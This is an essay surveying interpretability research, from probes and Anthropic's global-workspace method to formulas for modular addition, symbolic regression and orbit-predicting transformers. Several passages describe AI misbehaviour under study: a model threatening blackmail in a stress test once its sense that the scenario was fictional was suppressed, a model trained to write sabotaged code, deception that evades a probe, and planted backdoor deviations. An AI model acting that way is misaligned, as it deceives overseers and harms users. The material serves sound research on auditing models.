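Introducing an interview with Nanda on the 80,000 Hours podcast, Robert Wiblin reports that Nanda thinks the most ambitious vision of mechanistic interpretability is probably dead. Nanda says in the interview that he has become "a big convert to probes", the small classifiers that van Breda and Acar also tested. In his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025), he cites a study of whether a Claude model can tell that it is being tested, in which adding a pattern to the model's activations worked better than more complex methods.

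In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Leo Gao, first author on the sparse transformer work, defends the original goal of fully understanding how networks work. He compares simpler methods to debugging by printing a few values at a time, when a proper debugger would show at once which assumptions were wrong. Full understanding matters most when two explanations predict the same behavior, as when a model may be scheming. He also expects future systems to differ greatly from current ones, so a safety method that works for unknown reasons could stop working without warning. Someone who knows why it works has a better chance of foreseeing the failure.

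Gao concedes that full understanding may be impossible. Every existing method scores zero on the strictest tests of explanations that he and others can devise, so researchers have to use weaker tests. He takes this as a sign that the field has room to measure progress, but it is also a reason for auditors not to rely much on current explanations.

One commenter on Gao's post raises what seems the most serious difficulty for audits. To answer even one question about a model with certainty, a person would have to show that no hidden structure elsewhere in the network invalidates the answer, and that requires knowing about the whole network. A strong but incomplete argument is also hard to make, because when researchers switch off one part of a network, other parts may take over its function. Another commenter asks whether there might be a good explanation for every small region of inputs but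 none that covers them all, a possibility that neither the Dallas experiment nor the list circuit rules out.

But a third commenter points out that simple methods also have a weakness. If a developer trains a model until a probe no longer detects deception, the model may have become honest, or it may have come to deceive in a way that the probe misses. A detailed account of the mechanism might distinguish the two. So the case for seeking such an account is strongest for claims that an incomplete one cannot establish.

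### Reading what a model does not write

Work from 2026 fits neither camp neatly. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, do not try to reconstruct whole circuits in Claude. They look for internal patterns that would make the model more likely to produce a given word, now or later in the text. For each layer, they measure how a small change in the activations there alters the activations in the final layer, then average the result over many positions in a thousand prompts. This gives a matrix J, and the scores for all the words in the vocabulary are

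softmax(U · norm(Jh)),

where h is the current activation, norm rescales it, U is the model's own table for turning final activations into word scores, and softmax turns scores into probabilities. In effect, J stands in for all the remaining layers. The expression is a short formula with an enormous number of unreadable constants, and researchers learn from it by reading the words at the top of the resulting list.

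Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes a test with the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". Partway through the layers, "spider" appears near the top of the list, though the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", the model answered 6 instead of 8. In another test, a single edit replacing "France" with "China" changed the model's answers about the capital, the language, the continent and the currency, which is broader evidence than a graph for one prompt provides.

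These patterns account for less than a tenth of the model's internal activity. When the researchers removed the active ones throughout a text, Claude still wrote fluently and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before, but its performance on multi-step reasoning fell almost to zero. An auditor interested in plans and objectives might therefore learn a lot from a small part of the network. The neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, examined the work before publication, and Anthropic's team extended it partly in response to their questions.

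The researchers also returned to Anthropic's stress test with the fictional company's emails. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never blackmails anyone in that test. But "fake" and "fictional" were among the top words before it had written anything, and when the researchers suppressed the patterns for such words, the model sometimes did threaten blackmail. Its good behavior in the original test may therefore have depended partly on treating the scenario as staged. Suppressing patterns puts the model in an artificial state, so the experiment isn't evidence of how often it would threaten anyone in ordinary use. Still, the experiment addresses a problem that more testing alone cannot solve, and the researchers didn't need a full account of the model to run it.

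The method works best for concepts that have a name. In its basic form, it only finds concepts that correspond to a single token, although Gurnee and colleagues describe extensions to phrases. Words such as "secretly" and "fraud" exposed a model trained to write sabotaged code, but an unintended objective that no common word describes could be much harder to spot. The method's results for roughly the first third of the layers are also mostly noise.

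## Whether formulas are found inside language models

Advocates of formulas expect researchers to find short expressions inside trained networks, even networks that nobody built to be readable. Skeptics expect this only where the task itself follows a compact law. Arithmetic is a sensible place to start, since everyone agrees that addition has a formula, but a network that adds correctly might not use one.

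### Addition around a circle

Modular addition wraps around, as hours do on a clock. On a clock with 113 hours, numbered from 0 to 112, 100 + 50 is 37, because 150 − 113 = 37. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to do this addition, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. It eventually answered nearly all the other pairs correctly too. They then worked out by hand how it did the addition.

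The network represents each number as a point on a circle. For some whole number k, let w = 2πk/113. The network's embedding, the table that turns each token into a list of numbers, supplies the cosines and sines of wa and wb. The middle of the network combines them:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).

These are the coordinates of the point at angle w(a + b). Adding 113 to a + b moves the point through k full turns and back to where it was, so the wrapping takes care of itself. The network must still turn the point into an answer. It gives every candidate answer c a score, and the highest score wins:

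cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc).

The cosine and sine of wc are constants for each c, so the network can store them in its output weights. The score reaches 1, the maximum for a cosine, only when a + b and c differ by a multiple of 113, which makes c the right answer.

A single value of k leaves very little margin for error. With k = 14, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998, because 14 × 8 = 112 is almost exactly one full turn. The trained network therefore adds up five such waves:

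score(c) = Σₖ αₖ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113), for k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52,

where the αₖ are fitted weights. If all the weights were 1, the right answer would score 5 and the best wrong answer about 2.6.

Nanda and colleagues tested this account in several ways. The five-wave formula explained 95% of the variance in the network's scores, and its prediction error was only about a fifth of the network's own. They also looked for the trigonometric identities in the activity of the neurons. For k = 14, the part of that activity that should equal a multiple of cos(w(a + b)) came out as

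44.6 cos(wa)cos(wb) − 43.6 sin(wa)sin(wb),

plus smaller terms. The identity requires two equal coefficients with a minus sign between them, so this is very close.

The remaining tests changed the network. Of its 512 neurons, 433 followed a simple polynomial in the sines and cosines of a single frequency. When the researchers replaced those neurons with their polynomials, the error rose by 3% and accuracy stayed the same. Deleting any one of the five frequencies from the scores greatly increased the error, while deleting everything except the five cut the error by 70%. When the researchers removed the ten directions of neuron activity that carry the five frequencies, the network did worse than uniform guessing.

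This is probably the best example of a formula inside a transformer. A network with more than 200,000 parameters uses five frequencies and five weights for almost everything it does, and the formula describes its steps as well as its answers. However, the analysis took a lot of manual work, and Nanda and colleagues note that larger models use more circuits for much harder tasks. A skeptic can also point out that modular addition has about as compact a law as any task could.

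The training history is also relevant to oversight, because a developer who watched only the ordinary test results would not have seen the circular mechanism forming. The network had memorized its training pairs after about 1,400 rounds, but it did badly on new pairs until about round 10,000. The mechanism was already forming during most of that time. The researchers could tell because they measured the network's error on new pairs while keeping only the five frequencies, and that error had begun to fall.

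The same mathematics appears in other kinds of network. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports that an image-generating model trained to do modular addition with pictures also combines periodic features using trigonometric identities.

### Two mechanisms for the same sums

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) found that many networks that learn modular addition do not learn it this way. (Two of the four researchers, Liu and Tegmark, later worked on KANs.) The paper calls the mechanism described above the "clock". It has to multiply the cosines and sines of a and b, which a transformer can do through attention. In one version of their network, the researchers fixed the attention so that it could only average its inputs, and this version learned another method, which they call the "pizza".

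The pizza method begins with the point halfway between the points for a and b. Its first coordinate is

(cos(wa) + cos(wb))/2 = cos(w(a − b)/2) · cos(w(a + b)/2),

and the second is the same with sines of the sum. The midpoint therefore lies on a line through the center of the circle, and the direction of that line depends only on a + b. The network has to work out which line the midpoint is on, much like telling which slice of a pizza a piece of pepperoni is on. This requires absolute values, which ordinary neurons compute easily, but no multiplication of one input by the other. The two methods give a candidate c these scores:

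clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c)).

The extra factor is a weakness because it is zero when two numbers are opposite each other on the circle. On an ordinary 12-hour clock, 1 and 7 have their midpoint at the center, and so do 2 and 8. The network cannot distinguish these pairs using that circle alone, although their sums are 8 and 10. It compensates by using several circles with different values of k, since numbers that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another. The pizza network got 32.8% of the sums right when Zhong and colleagues left it only one circle, and 91.4% when they left it three.

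As with the two ways a KAN can multiply, the answers alone do not show which method a network uses, but the scores do. After the researchers isolated a single circle in the pizza network, the pizza formula explained 99% of the variance in its scores, compared with 75% for the clock formula. A researcher who had never thought of the pizza method might have accepted 75% as a decent approximation and attributed the rest to noise.

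Small changes in a network's design or its random starting point can determine which method it learns. Some networks run several imperfect copies of the pizza method at once, and others arrange the numbers on lines or more complicated curves instead of circles. This variety makes auditing harder, because knowing one network's mechanism is not enough to know the mechanism of another trained on the same data.

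Some of the variety may depend on how detailed the description is. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that clocks and pizzas both carry out an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders. For example, the only number below 15 that leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3, and 3 when divided by 5, is 8. In one of Zhong and colleagues' pizza networks, which adds on a clock with 59 hours, a neuron with k = 15 that responds strongly to one number also responds strongly to numbers four places away. A group of such neurons narrows the answer to roughly every fourth number, and several groups together leave only one. If the paper is right, one short description fits both mechanisms, but it leaves out the extra factor that makes the pizza network less reliable on some pairs of numbers.

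### Addition in language models

These networks learned only modular addition, in which sums wrap around. A language model learns ordinary addition from text, along with everything else. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied three mid-sized language models and found that they represent numbers on a generalized helix. A helix circles as it rises, like a spiral staircase. If each turn covered ten numbers, a number's position on the circle would give its last digit and its height would give its rough size.

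They propose that the models add with the clock method, turning the helices for a and b into the helix for a + b and reading off the answer. They used helices to model the outputs of attention heads and feed-forward blocks, as well as the inputs to single neurons, and checked their account by intervening in the models. The helix had a strong causal role in addition and subtraction, and played some part in multiplication, integer division and modular arithmetic.

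Nikankin and colleagues argue instead that language models do arithmetic with a collection of heuristics, narrow rules that each apply to some problems and together usually give the right answer. The two views may conflict less than they seem to. A neuron that responds whenever a sum ends in 7 follows a narrow rule, but its response is also a periodic function of the sum, so a few waves can approximate it. Kantamneni and Tegmark's claim is about how a model represents and combines numbers, and a model could store numbers on a helix and still use many separate rules to compute an answer from them.

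The views do predict different results on untested sums. A model with one general procedure should have about the same error rate on all sums of a given length, but one with a collection of rules should fail wherever none of them applies. A formula fitted to the sums that the second model gets right would not reveal those failures. This difference matters more to an auditor than whether the internal curves look like waves.

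### Symbolic regression on a language model's answers

Tan and colleagues, whose SymTorch software replaces parts of networks with formulas, also used it to study a language model's arithmetic from the outside. They asked Llama-3.2-1B, a small model from Meta, to add and multiply three-digit numbers, convert Celsius to Fahrenheit, and count the 1s in a string of six binary digits. They recorded the numbers in each question and the model's final answer, then had PySR look for an equation connecting them. For multiplication, it chose

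x₁(x₀ + 1/(1.66 − 31.3 sin x₀)).

This is the correct product, x₀x₁, plus a correction. For one of the questions, 484 × 726, the right answer is 351,384, and the equation gives a number about 165 lower.

Tan and colleagues interpret such corrections as systematic errors by the model. That is hard to believe for this equation. The sine treats x₀ as an angle in radians, so its value jumps almost at random from one whole number to the next, and there is no obvious reason for a language model's mistakes to follow it. At x₀ = 223, the denominator is so close to zero that the correction is more than a hundred times x₁. The search could use only addition, multiplication, reciprocals, sines and exponentials, and it may well have used spikes like this one to fit a few wrong answers. An auditor could test this by asking the model to multiply 223 by several different numbers.

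For every task except counting, the correct equation was among PySR's candidates, though PySR did not pick it as the best. This is a modest result, because PySR lists an equation for each length, and x₀x₁ is so short that it would appear on the list for any model whose products are usually close. Tan and colleagues suggest that the failure on counting may be related to theorems that transformers cannot, in general, count exactly in strings of any length. But these strings all have six digits, so a likelier explanation is that the correct equation is much longer than the others, since it adds six variables, or that the model counts badly. Testing the model on all 64 such strings would show how accurately it counts.

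These equations describe the model's answers to one type of question, not how it computes them. If Llama-3.2-1B adds numbers by representing them on a helix, this experiment would not reveal it.

### Equations in place of layers

A second experiment does put equations inside a language model. Tan and colleagues replaced the feed-forward blocks in some of the 28 layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Each block has 1,536 inputs and 1,536 outputs, far too many for symbolic regression. The researchers therefore compressed each block's input to 32 numbers and its output to 8 using principal component analysis, a standard method that finds the directions in which data vary most. They then used PySR to search for eight equations per block, each with up to 32 variables.

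They measured the damage in perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens that a model is choosing among. The unmodified model scored 10.79. To decide which blocks to replace, they tried each one separately and began with those whose replacement did the least harm, all of them near the middle of the model. They also ran two controls. One compressed the input and output in the same way but kept the original block, and the other took the block out, passing its input straight through. The increases in perplexity were as follows:

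| Blocks changed | Equations | Compression only | Block removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.444 | 0.451 | 0.565 |
| 2 | 0.973 | 1.004 | 1.289 |
| 3 | 1.651 | 1.653 | 2.249 |
| 4 | 2.547 | 2.955 | 3.815 |
| 7 | 6.375 | 10.059 | 9.262 |
| 10 | 19.723 | 58.727 | 40.816 |

Tan and colleagues say that the equations and compression alone reduce performance by nearly the same amount in most settings, and conclude that compression causes most of the loss. This fits the first three rows, where the equations imitate the compressed block rather well. From four blocks on, however, the equations do clearly better than compression alone, which is odd because they imitate the very blocks they outperform. Perhaps the original blocks handle inputs distorted by several rounds of compression poorly, while the simpler equations are less sensitive to changes in their input.

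Removing one block worsens performance by 0.565, and replacing it with equations worsens performance by 0.444, so the equations recover only about a fifth of what the block contributes. With four blocks, they recover a third. Tan and colleagues take this improvement as a sign that the equations capture what the blocks do. Some of it may instead come from the average activation, because the compression works with differences from that average. If the reconstruction adds the average back, even equations that always gave zero would supply the block's average output. A control that replaced each block with its average output would have distinguished between the two explanations.

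Starting with the least important blocks suits the researchers' aim of speeding up a model, but those blocks also have the least to explain. When the researchers replaced three evenly spaced blocks, perplexity rose by 3.14, nearly twice as much as with the three best choices. The method failed completely on one of the earliest blocks, where compression raised perplexity by 4.8 and replacement with equations raised it by 1,982. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that the equations might do worse on other text, since all the tests used text from the same collection as the text used for fitting.

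The paper does not print any of the equations for Qwen's blocks or explain what any of them means. They would be hard to explain because their variables are unnamed mixtures of 1,536 activations. The experiment is therefore good evidence that short equations can replace a small part of a language model with some loss of quality, but it does not yet show anyone learning something about a language model from an equation.

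### Why the same software works in physics

SymTorch does much better on networks for physics. It recovered sin(3.144x) · e^(−1.981t), almost exactly the true formula for the temperature along a cooling rod, from a network trained on ten data points and the equation for heat flow. It also recovered force laws from networks trained to predict how particles move. In these networks, one component computes a "message" from each particle to each of the others.

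The size of these messages strongly affected whether the law could be recovered. The particles moved in two dimensions, so two numbers are enough to describe a force. When Tan and colleagues limited each message to two numbers, they recovered the correct form of the law in all eight attempts, two for each of four kinds of force. When they allowed 100 numbers, they succeeded in only four of eight, although the two versions predicted the particles' motion about equally well. A language model is much more like the second version, because its ordinary training doesn't force it to represent a quantity in as few numbers as possible.

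Even a network with the right number of variables may not use the ones a person would choose. Tan and colleagues gave a network ten scrambled measurements of the Lorenz system, a famous model of chaotic weather with three variables, and let it find three variables of its own. The first of the true equations says that one variable changes at the rate 10(y − x). The first equation that SymTorch extracted was

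(−0.14x₂ + 11.59)(x₂ − x₀) + (0.82x₁ + 4.16)(0.50x₂ + 0.61x₀ + x₁ + 7.09) − 34.48.

The three extracted equations reproduce the system's behavior well, and a change of variables brings them close to the familiar Lorenz equations. A physicist who knows the Lorenz system can make that change, but nobody knows which variables to change to for the inside of a language model.

Even when a domain has a compact law, symbolic regression may not recover it from a network. Tan and colleagues cite work by Vafa and colleagues on transformers that learned to predict the orbits of planets. The predictions were accurate, but symbolic regression on them gave different force laws for different samples, and none of them was Newton's. This result is consistent with the skeptics' argument, which is only that a readable formula requires a compact law. It is a bigger problem for advocates, because the network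 was accurate in a domain with a famous short law, and symbolic regression still did not find that law.

### Equations for embeddings and for pushes

Two other approaches get equations out of language models by narrowing what the equations have to explain. In *From Embeddings to Equations*, Khorshidi, Yazdanjue and colleagues (2025) start from the output of ModernBERT, a text model that turns a passage into 768 numbers. They split these numbers into groups and use an evolutionary search to find a short program for each group. The score for a label, such as "positive review", is the sum of the programs' outputs. They repeat the search 30 times for each dataset and keep the simplest result that performs nearly as well as the best.

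On movie reviews, the equations reached an F1 score of about 0.95, where 1 means no false positives and no misses. Sorting newsgroup posts into 20 topics was the hardest of the five tasks. The researchers describe the equations as compact, human-readable and auditable, but this is true only of the last step. ModernBERT's 149 million parameters, which turn a review into numbers, remain as opaque as before, and so do the coordinates that the equations use. The equations also don't seem to explain a decision that a language model was already making. The researchers used ModernBERT without training it for these tasks, so there was no existing sentiment classifier for the equations to approximate.

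Nettasinghe and Joseph (2026), in *As Language Models Scale, Low-order Linear Depth Dynamics Emerge*, ask a narrower question. When researchers steer a language model by adding a pattern for some concept, such as toxicity, at one layer, the effect on the final output depends on what all the later layers do to that pattern. Nettasinghe and Joseph hold the rest of the prompt fixed, follow only the last token, and describe the disturbance at each layer with 32 numbers, r. For a push of strength u at layer ℓ,

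r(ℓ + 1) ≈ A(ℓ) · r(ℓ) + B(ℓ) · u,

where A(ℓ) is a table of 32 × 32 numbers and B(ℓ) is a list of 32. To predict the effect of a push at one layer, they multiply its B by the tables for all the later layers. If there were only one number per layer and each later layer enlarged it by 10%, a push ten layers before the end would arrive 2.6 times as large.

They predicted how the effect of a push varies from layer to layer in GPT-2-large and compared the predictions with measurements on the full model. The rank correlation was 0.99 or higher on every dataset they show, including ones for irony, hate speech and sentiment. They also used their equations to find efficient ways to spread a push over many layers. Pushing equally at every layer often took two to five times as much energy for the same effect.

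The linearity alone is unsurprising, because a small enough change to almost any smooth system has a roughly linear effect. It is more interesting that 32 numbers are enough, and that they work better on larger models. The average rank correlation rose from 0.77 for the smallest GPT-2 to 0.81 for the next and 0.995 for GPT-2-large. This goes against the idea that larger models must be harder to describe in every respect. But three old models from one family are weak evidence for a trend, and most of the improvement came between the second and third models.

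An auditor could use these equations to work out where to intervene in a model, or how strongly it would react to a disturbance. The equations apply to one prompt at a time, and they describe how a disturbance affects the model, not why it gave its original answer. Each layer also needs its own table of 1,024 numbers, so the equations are simpler for a computer to use than for a person to read.

### The behavior nobody has tried to write down

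Arithmetic is the only language model behavior in these studies that has a short formula in variables people understand. Kantamneni and Tegmark offer such a formula for the model's steps, while Tan and colleagues' equations cover only its answers. Researchers also have equations for sentiment and topics, but in unnamed coordinates, and their equations for toxicity and irony describe the effect of a push. The polynomials that Adler and colleagues found in a model of simple stories are closer to a formula for a behavior, though the researchers needed a separate tool to find out what the polynomials represented.

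None of these studies looks for a formula for refusing a request, deceiving a user or exceeding the authorized scope of a task. The skeptics' prediction has therefore held up so far, but mostly because nobody has tested it on these behaviors, which matter most to auditors and are where the skeptics are most confident.

A first test would be fairly easy to set up. Researchers could vary a few named properties of a task, such as how much money an action would cost, whether anyone could undo it and how clearly the user had permitted it. They could then record how often a model went ahead without asking and run symbolic regression on the results. A short formula that also predicted the model's behavior on new kinds of tasks would seriously weaken the skeptics' case. If no formula predicted behavior much better than the model's average rate of going ahead, advocates would have to argue that the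 researchers had picked the wrong variables.

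## Whether a formula that fits describes what the system does

Suppose that someone ran the test just described and found a short formula for how often a model goes ahead without permission. Advocates of formulas would point to the close fit. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability would want to know whether the model computes anything like the formula. They would be arguing about different claims, which need different evidence:

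| Claim | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| The formula predicts the system's outputs on a sample | A small error on similar inputs that nobody used for fitting |
| It predicts the outputs on every input in a stated range | A test of every input, or a proof about the system |
| It names the computation that produces the outputs | Changes to internal parts that have the effects the formula predicts |

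The modular-addition network that Nanda and colleagues studied is a rare case in which researchers can check a formula against both a network's outputs and its internal workings. It has only 12,769 possible inputs, so they can run every one, and they also replaced its neurons with the polynomials from their explanation. Most formulas are checked only against outputs. Even a perfect match on every input would not show how a network computes its outputs, since two networks can compute the same function by different steps.

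### A deviation that tests miss

Researchers often report the quality of a fit as R², which compares the formula's errors with the spread of the outputs:

R² = 1 − (mean squared error) / (variance of the outputs).

Suppose that a network follows a formula exactly, except on a share p of inputs, where its output is off by 10 standard deviations. Each of those inputs has a squared error of 100 times the variance, so

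R² = 1 − 100p.

If p is 0.00001, or one input in 100,000, R² is 0.999, which almost anyone would call an excellent fit. An auditor who runs 10,000 random tests has about a 90% chance (0.99999^10,000) of seeing no deviation, in which case the R² she measures is exactly 1. She would need about 300,000 tests for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. If users give the system a million tasks a day, it deviates about ten times a day.

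Some researchers accept much looser fits. In *Interpretable Machine Learning for Thermoelectric Materials Design with Kolmogorov–Arnold Networks*, Fronzi, Stampfl and colleagues (2025) trained KANs to predict electrical properties of crystals and set a cutoff of R² = 0.9 for replacing a learned curve with a named function. They say this cutoff best balanced interpretability and reliability because it allowed approximate functions that may reflect physical trends. By the arithmetic above, the cutoff would allow p = 0.001, a hundred times as many deviations as in the example.

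An R² of 0.9 can mean large errors on a few inputs or an error of about a third of a standard deviation on every input, and R² alone does not distinguish the two. The curves that Fronzi and colleagues replaced are smooth and have only 12 segments, which leaves little room for a narrow spike, so the errors are probably spread across inputs. An auditor who fits a formula to the behavior of a whole language model has no similar assurance. Fronzi and colleagues also checked the named functions only within the range of their data, so even a much higher R² would not show whether the formulas hold for crystals outside that range.

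Physicists have good reasons to accept inexact formulas. Tan and colleagues describe F = ma as deliberately inexact, since adding terms for drag or relativity would make it harder to read and barely more accurate. Physicists also know roughly when the missing terms matter, for instance at speeds near that of light. A few points that deviate from the formula, which a physicist can treat as noise, may be an auditor's main finding, because users of an AI system can deliberately search for inputs where the formula fails. Once one user finds an input that triggers a forbidden action, others can repeat it as often as they like, however rare it is among random inputs. An attacker may even have planted the deviation during training.

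### Accurate orbits and wrong forces

Planetary motion has two famous descriptions. Kepler described orbits as ellipses, which is enough to predict where a planet will be. Newton explained them by a force between the planet and the sun,

F = G·m₁m₂/r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, asked whether a transformer that predicts orbits has anything like Newton's account. They trained one with 109 million parameters on the coordinates of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. On systems it had not seen, its predictions had an R² above 0.9999.

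The network outputs positions, so there were no forces to fit a formula to. Vafa and colleagues therefore trained it further, on the true forces in about 9,000 systems with one planet each, and had it predict the forces in 1,000 others. They made this fairly easy by including two true forces from each of the other systems in the training data and by testing only on moments that resembled the training examples. They then used PySR to look for a formula that gives the predicted force from m₁, m₂ and r. They did this five times, with a different sample of 1,000 predictions each time. Three of the results were

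F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁))

F ∝ sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁)

F ∝ cos(cos(e^m₂)).

The other two are no closer to Newton's law, and three of the five leave out distance. As a control, the researchers ran the same search on the predictions of a simple "oracle", which was given the true masses, positions and velocities and averaged the forces from the two most similar known cases. The search recovered Newton's law from all five samples, so the method can find the law when the predictions follow it.

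Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample. That conclusion goes beyond what the experiment shows. Their appendix describes the five samples as draws from the predictions of a single network, which computes a single function. If that function has no short formula in masses and distance, the search will return whatever formula happens to fit each sample, much as KAN extraction can give a new formula on every run. They also do not report how well the five formulas fit. A cosine of a cosine always lies between 0.54 and 1, so the first formula above cannot vary by even a factor of two, whereas Newton's force drops to a quarter when the distance doubles. The formulas are good evidence that the network's force predictions do not obey Newton's law, but poor evidence of what they follow instead.

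Besides these formulas, another test by Vafa and colleagues counts against the view that the network uses Newtonian mechanics. They trained copies of the network on 100 small datasets, each with a different simple function of the masses, positions and velocities as its target. A network that relied on those quantities should give similar answers for similar states, but this one often gave different answers for similar states and similar answers for very different ones. Both tests measure what the network does after further training, so they are indirect evidence about how the original network predicts orbits.

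The researchers also gave three language models, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the coordinates of a planet at 450 moments and the force at 10 of them, and asked for the rest. Most of the predictions were poor, although the models' training text must have contained Newton's law many times over. (The prompt did not tell them that the numbers were forces, and newer models have since replaced all three.)

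A network trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello shows even more clearly how outputs can mislead. Its preferred next move is legal more than 99% of the time. But when Vafa and colleagues trained such a network further to output the board, it often got the board wrong, and the wrong board frequently allowed exactly the same moves as the right one. The network seems to recover only as much of the board as it needs to find legal moves. An auditor who fitted the rules of Othello to its moves would get a nearly perfect fit and could easily conclude, wrongly, that the network keeps track of the whole board.

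### What the architecture contributed

Physics networks can yield the true law if researchers design them to do so. *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases* (Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2020) introduced the particle networks that Tan and colleagues later rebuilt. In these networks, one component computes the messages between particles, and a second turns the sum of the messages reaching each particle into its acceleration.

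In the original experiments, success depended heavily on how compact the messages were. Symbolic regression recovered the force law in all eight simulations when a message had as many numbers as the space had dimensions, but in none when it had 100 numbers that training did not restrict. With 100 numbers and an L1 penalty, which pushes unneeded numbers toward zero, it recovered six of the eight. Tan and colleagues had more success with unrestricted messages, finding the right form for four of the eight components they tried (two for each of four forces). In the original experiments, the networks with small messages and those with unrestricted messages predicted the accelerations about equally well. For particles joined by springs in two dimensions, their errors were 0.046 and 0.047. But when Cranmer and colleagues compared the messages in those two networks with the true forces, R² was 1.000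 for the small messages and 0.032 for the unrestricted ones. An auditor who saw only the predictions could not have known which of these networks computes something like a force.

The reason for the difference is a short piece of algebra. Suppose that the network predicts perfectly for any number of particles, and leave mass aside. Let g be the component that turns the summed messages into a force. If a particle has one neighbor, which sends the message e₁ and exerts the force f₁, then g(e₁) = f₁. With a second neighbor,

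g(e₁ + e₂) = f₁ + f₂ = g(e₁) + g(e₂).

If g is reasonably well-behaved, this means it is linear. If messages and forces both have two numbers and g is reversible, each message must be the true force in stretched or rotated coordinates. But if a message has 100 numbers and a force has two, there are at least 98 independent ways to change the message without changing the force. Without a penalty on the messages, training does little to keep irrelevant information out of those directions, and a formula fitted to one of the 100 numbers may mostly describe this irrelevant information.

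The architecture thus supplied three pieces of physics: the same rule holds for every pair, the effects add up, and each effect has only a few components. The researchers supplied more by training the network on accelerations, which differ from forces only by a factor of mass, and by giving the symbolic regression program the distance between the particles as a ready-made variable. When they ran a similar program directly on the data for six particles, without a network, it fitted badly. Its equation for the acceleration of particle 2 used coordinates of particles 1, 4 and 6 but not the position of particle 2 itself.

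Even a successful extraction can produce a formula the researchers did not expect. Tan and colleagues note that their formulas for two of the force laws lack the mass of the particle that receives the message. The component apparently computes the acceleration that each neighbor causes, not the force. Dividing by the mass before adding gives the same predictions as dividing afterwards, so the training data cannot favor either, and only a formula for the component could reveal which one the system does.

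The contrast with the orbit network is not controlled, because the two studies used different data and trained for different outputs. A closer comparison is a graph network, cited by Vafa and colleagues, that did yield Newton's law of gravitation from orbital data after its designers had built in his laws of motion. The most direct follow-up is *From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026), whose first author also led the work on KANs. Liu and colleagues kept the transformer and asked how little they would have to change.

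Liu, Sanborn and colleagues trace part of the failure to how the original network received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate token with a random starting representation. The network therefore had to learn from examples that bin 3,000 lies next to bin 3,001, and it did so imperfectly. In the released network, the best linear readout of a coordinate has an R² of only about 0.86, and a circular orbit turns into four fuzzy clusters. With positions this imprecise, the network can hardly compute the distance r, let alone 1/r². In smaller experiments with waves, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues found that doubling the number of bins requires somewhat more than twice as much data for an equally good map.

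They then gave the network plain numbers instead of tokens, added noise to its training examples so that small errors would not build up, and varied how many past positions it could use. For a short time step h,

next position ≈ 2 × (current position) − (previous position) + h² × acceleration.

A network that works out the acceleration from gravity therefore needs only two positions. A network with a long history can instead fit an ellipse to the past positions and continue the curve. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues report that networks with long histories fit ellipses, while networks limited to the immediate past came to represent Newtonian forces. Language models receive their input as tokens and read long histories, so by this account their standard design favors neither smooth representations nor simple local rules.

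A favorable architecture does not guarantee that the formula and the network agree on new inputs. Cranmer and colleagues also extracted a formula for how densely dark matter clusters around a given clump of it. They held back the densest 20% of the clumps, trained on the rest and compared average errors:

| | Clumps used in training | Densest clumps |
|---|---|---|
| Network | 0.063 | 0.142 |
| Formula | 0.081 | 0.089 |

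The formula holds up on the densest clumps, where the network does not. That is useful to an astronomer, but it is a problem for anyone using the formula to audit the network. Their errors on these clumps differ by 0.053 on average, so their predictions must differ by at least that much on average. The formula therefore describes dark matter better than it describes the network it came from. Tan and colleagues report something similar for their Lorenz equations, which predicted new trajectories better than the network did.

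### Formulas for one neighborhood

If no short formula fits everywhere, an auditor might settle for one that fits near a particular input. LIME, a widely used method, makes many small changes to an input, records the outputs and fits a linear formula to the results. SLIME, which Kei Sen Fong and Mehul Motani introduced in 2025, uses symbolic regression instead, so its local formula can be curved. If a network computes x², SLIME could find x² itself, while LIME's formula near x = 3 is roughly 6x − 9, which gives 15 at x = 4 instead of 16.

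Tan and colleagues include SLIME in their software. Their version collects the real examples closest to the chosen input and adds artificial ones scattered around it. It then looks for the formula s that comes closest to the network f by minimizing

Σ w(z)·(f(z) − s(z))² over artificial points z, plus M · Σ (f(z) − s(z))² over real ones.

The weight w(z) shrinks with distance from the chosen input, and M determines how much the real examples count. These examples help keep the formula accurate on inputs that actually occur, which LIME's randomly changed inputs may not resemble.

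The comparison of SLIME with LIME used eight tabular datasets, six for classification and two for regression. For each dataset, a network was trained and five inputs were picked at random. SLIME's formulas consistently matched the networks more closely than LIME's did. That is expected, because a search that can return a line or a curve should seldom do worse than one restricted to lines. The test covered only 40 inputs and checked each formula only near its own input, so the result supports a claim only about nearby samples.

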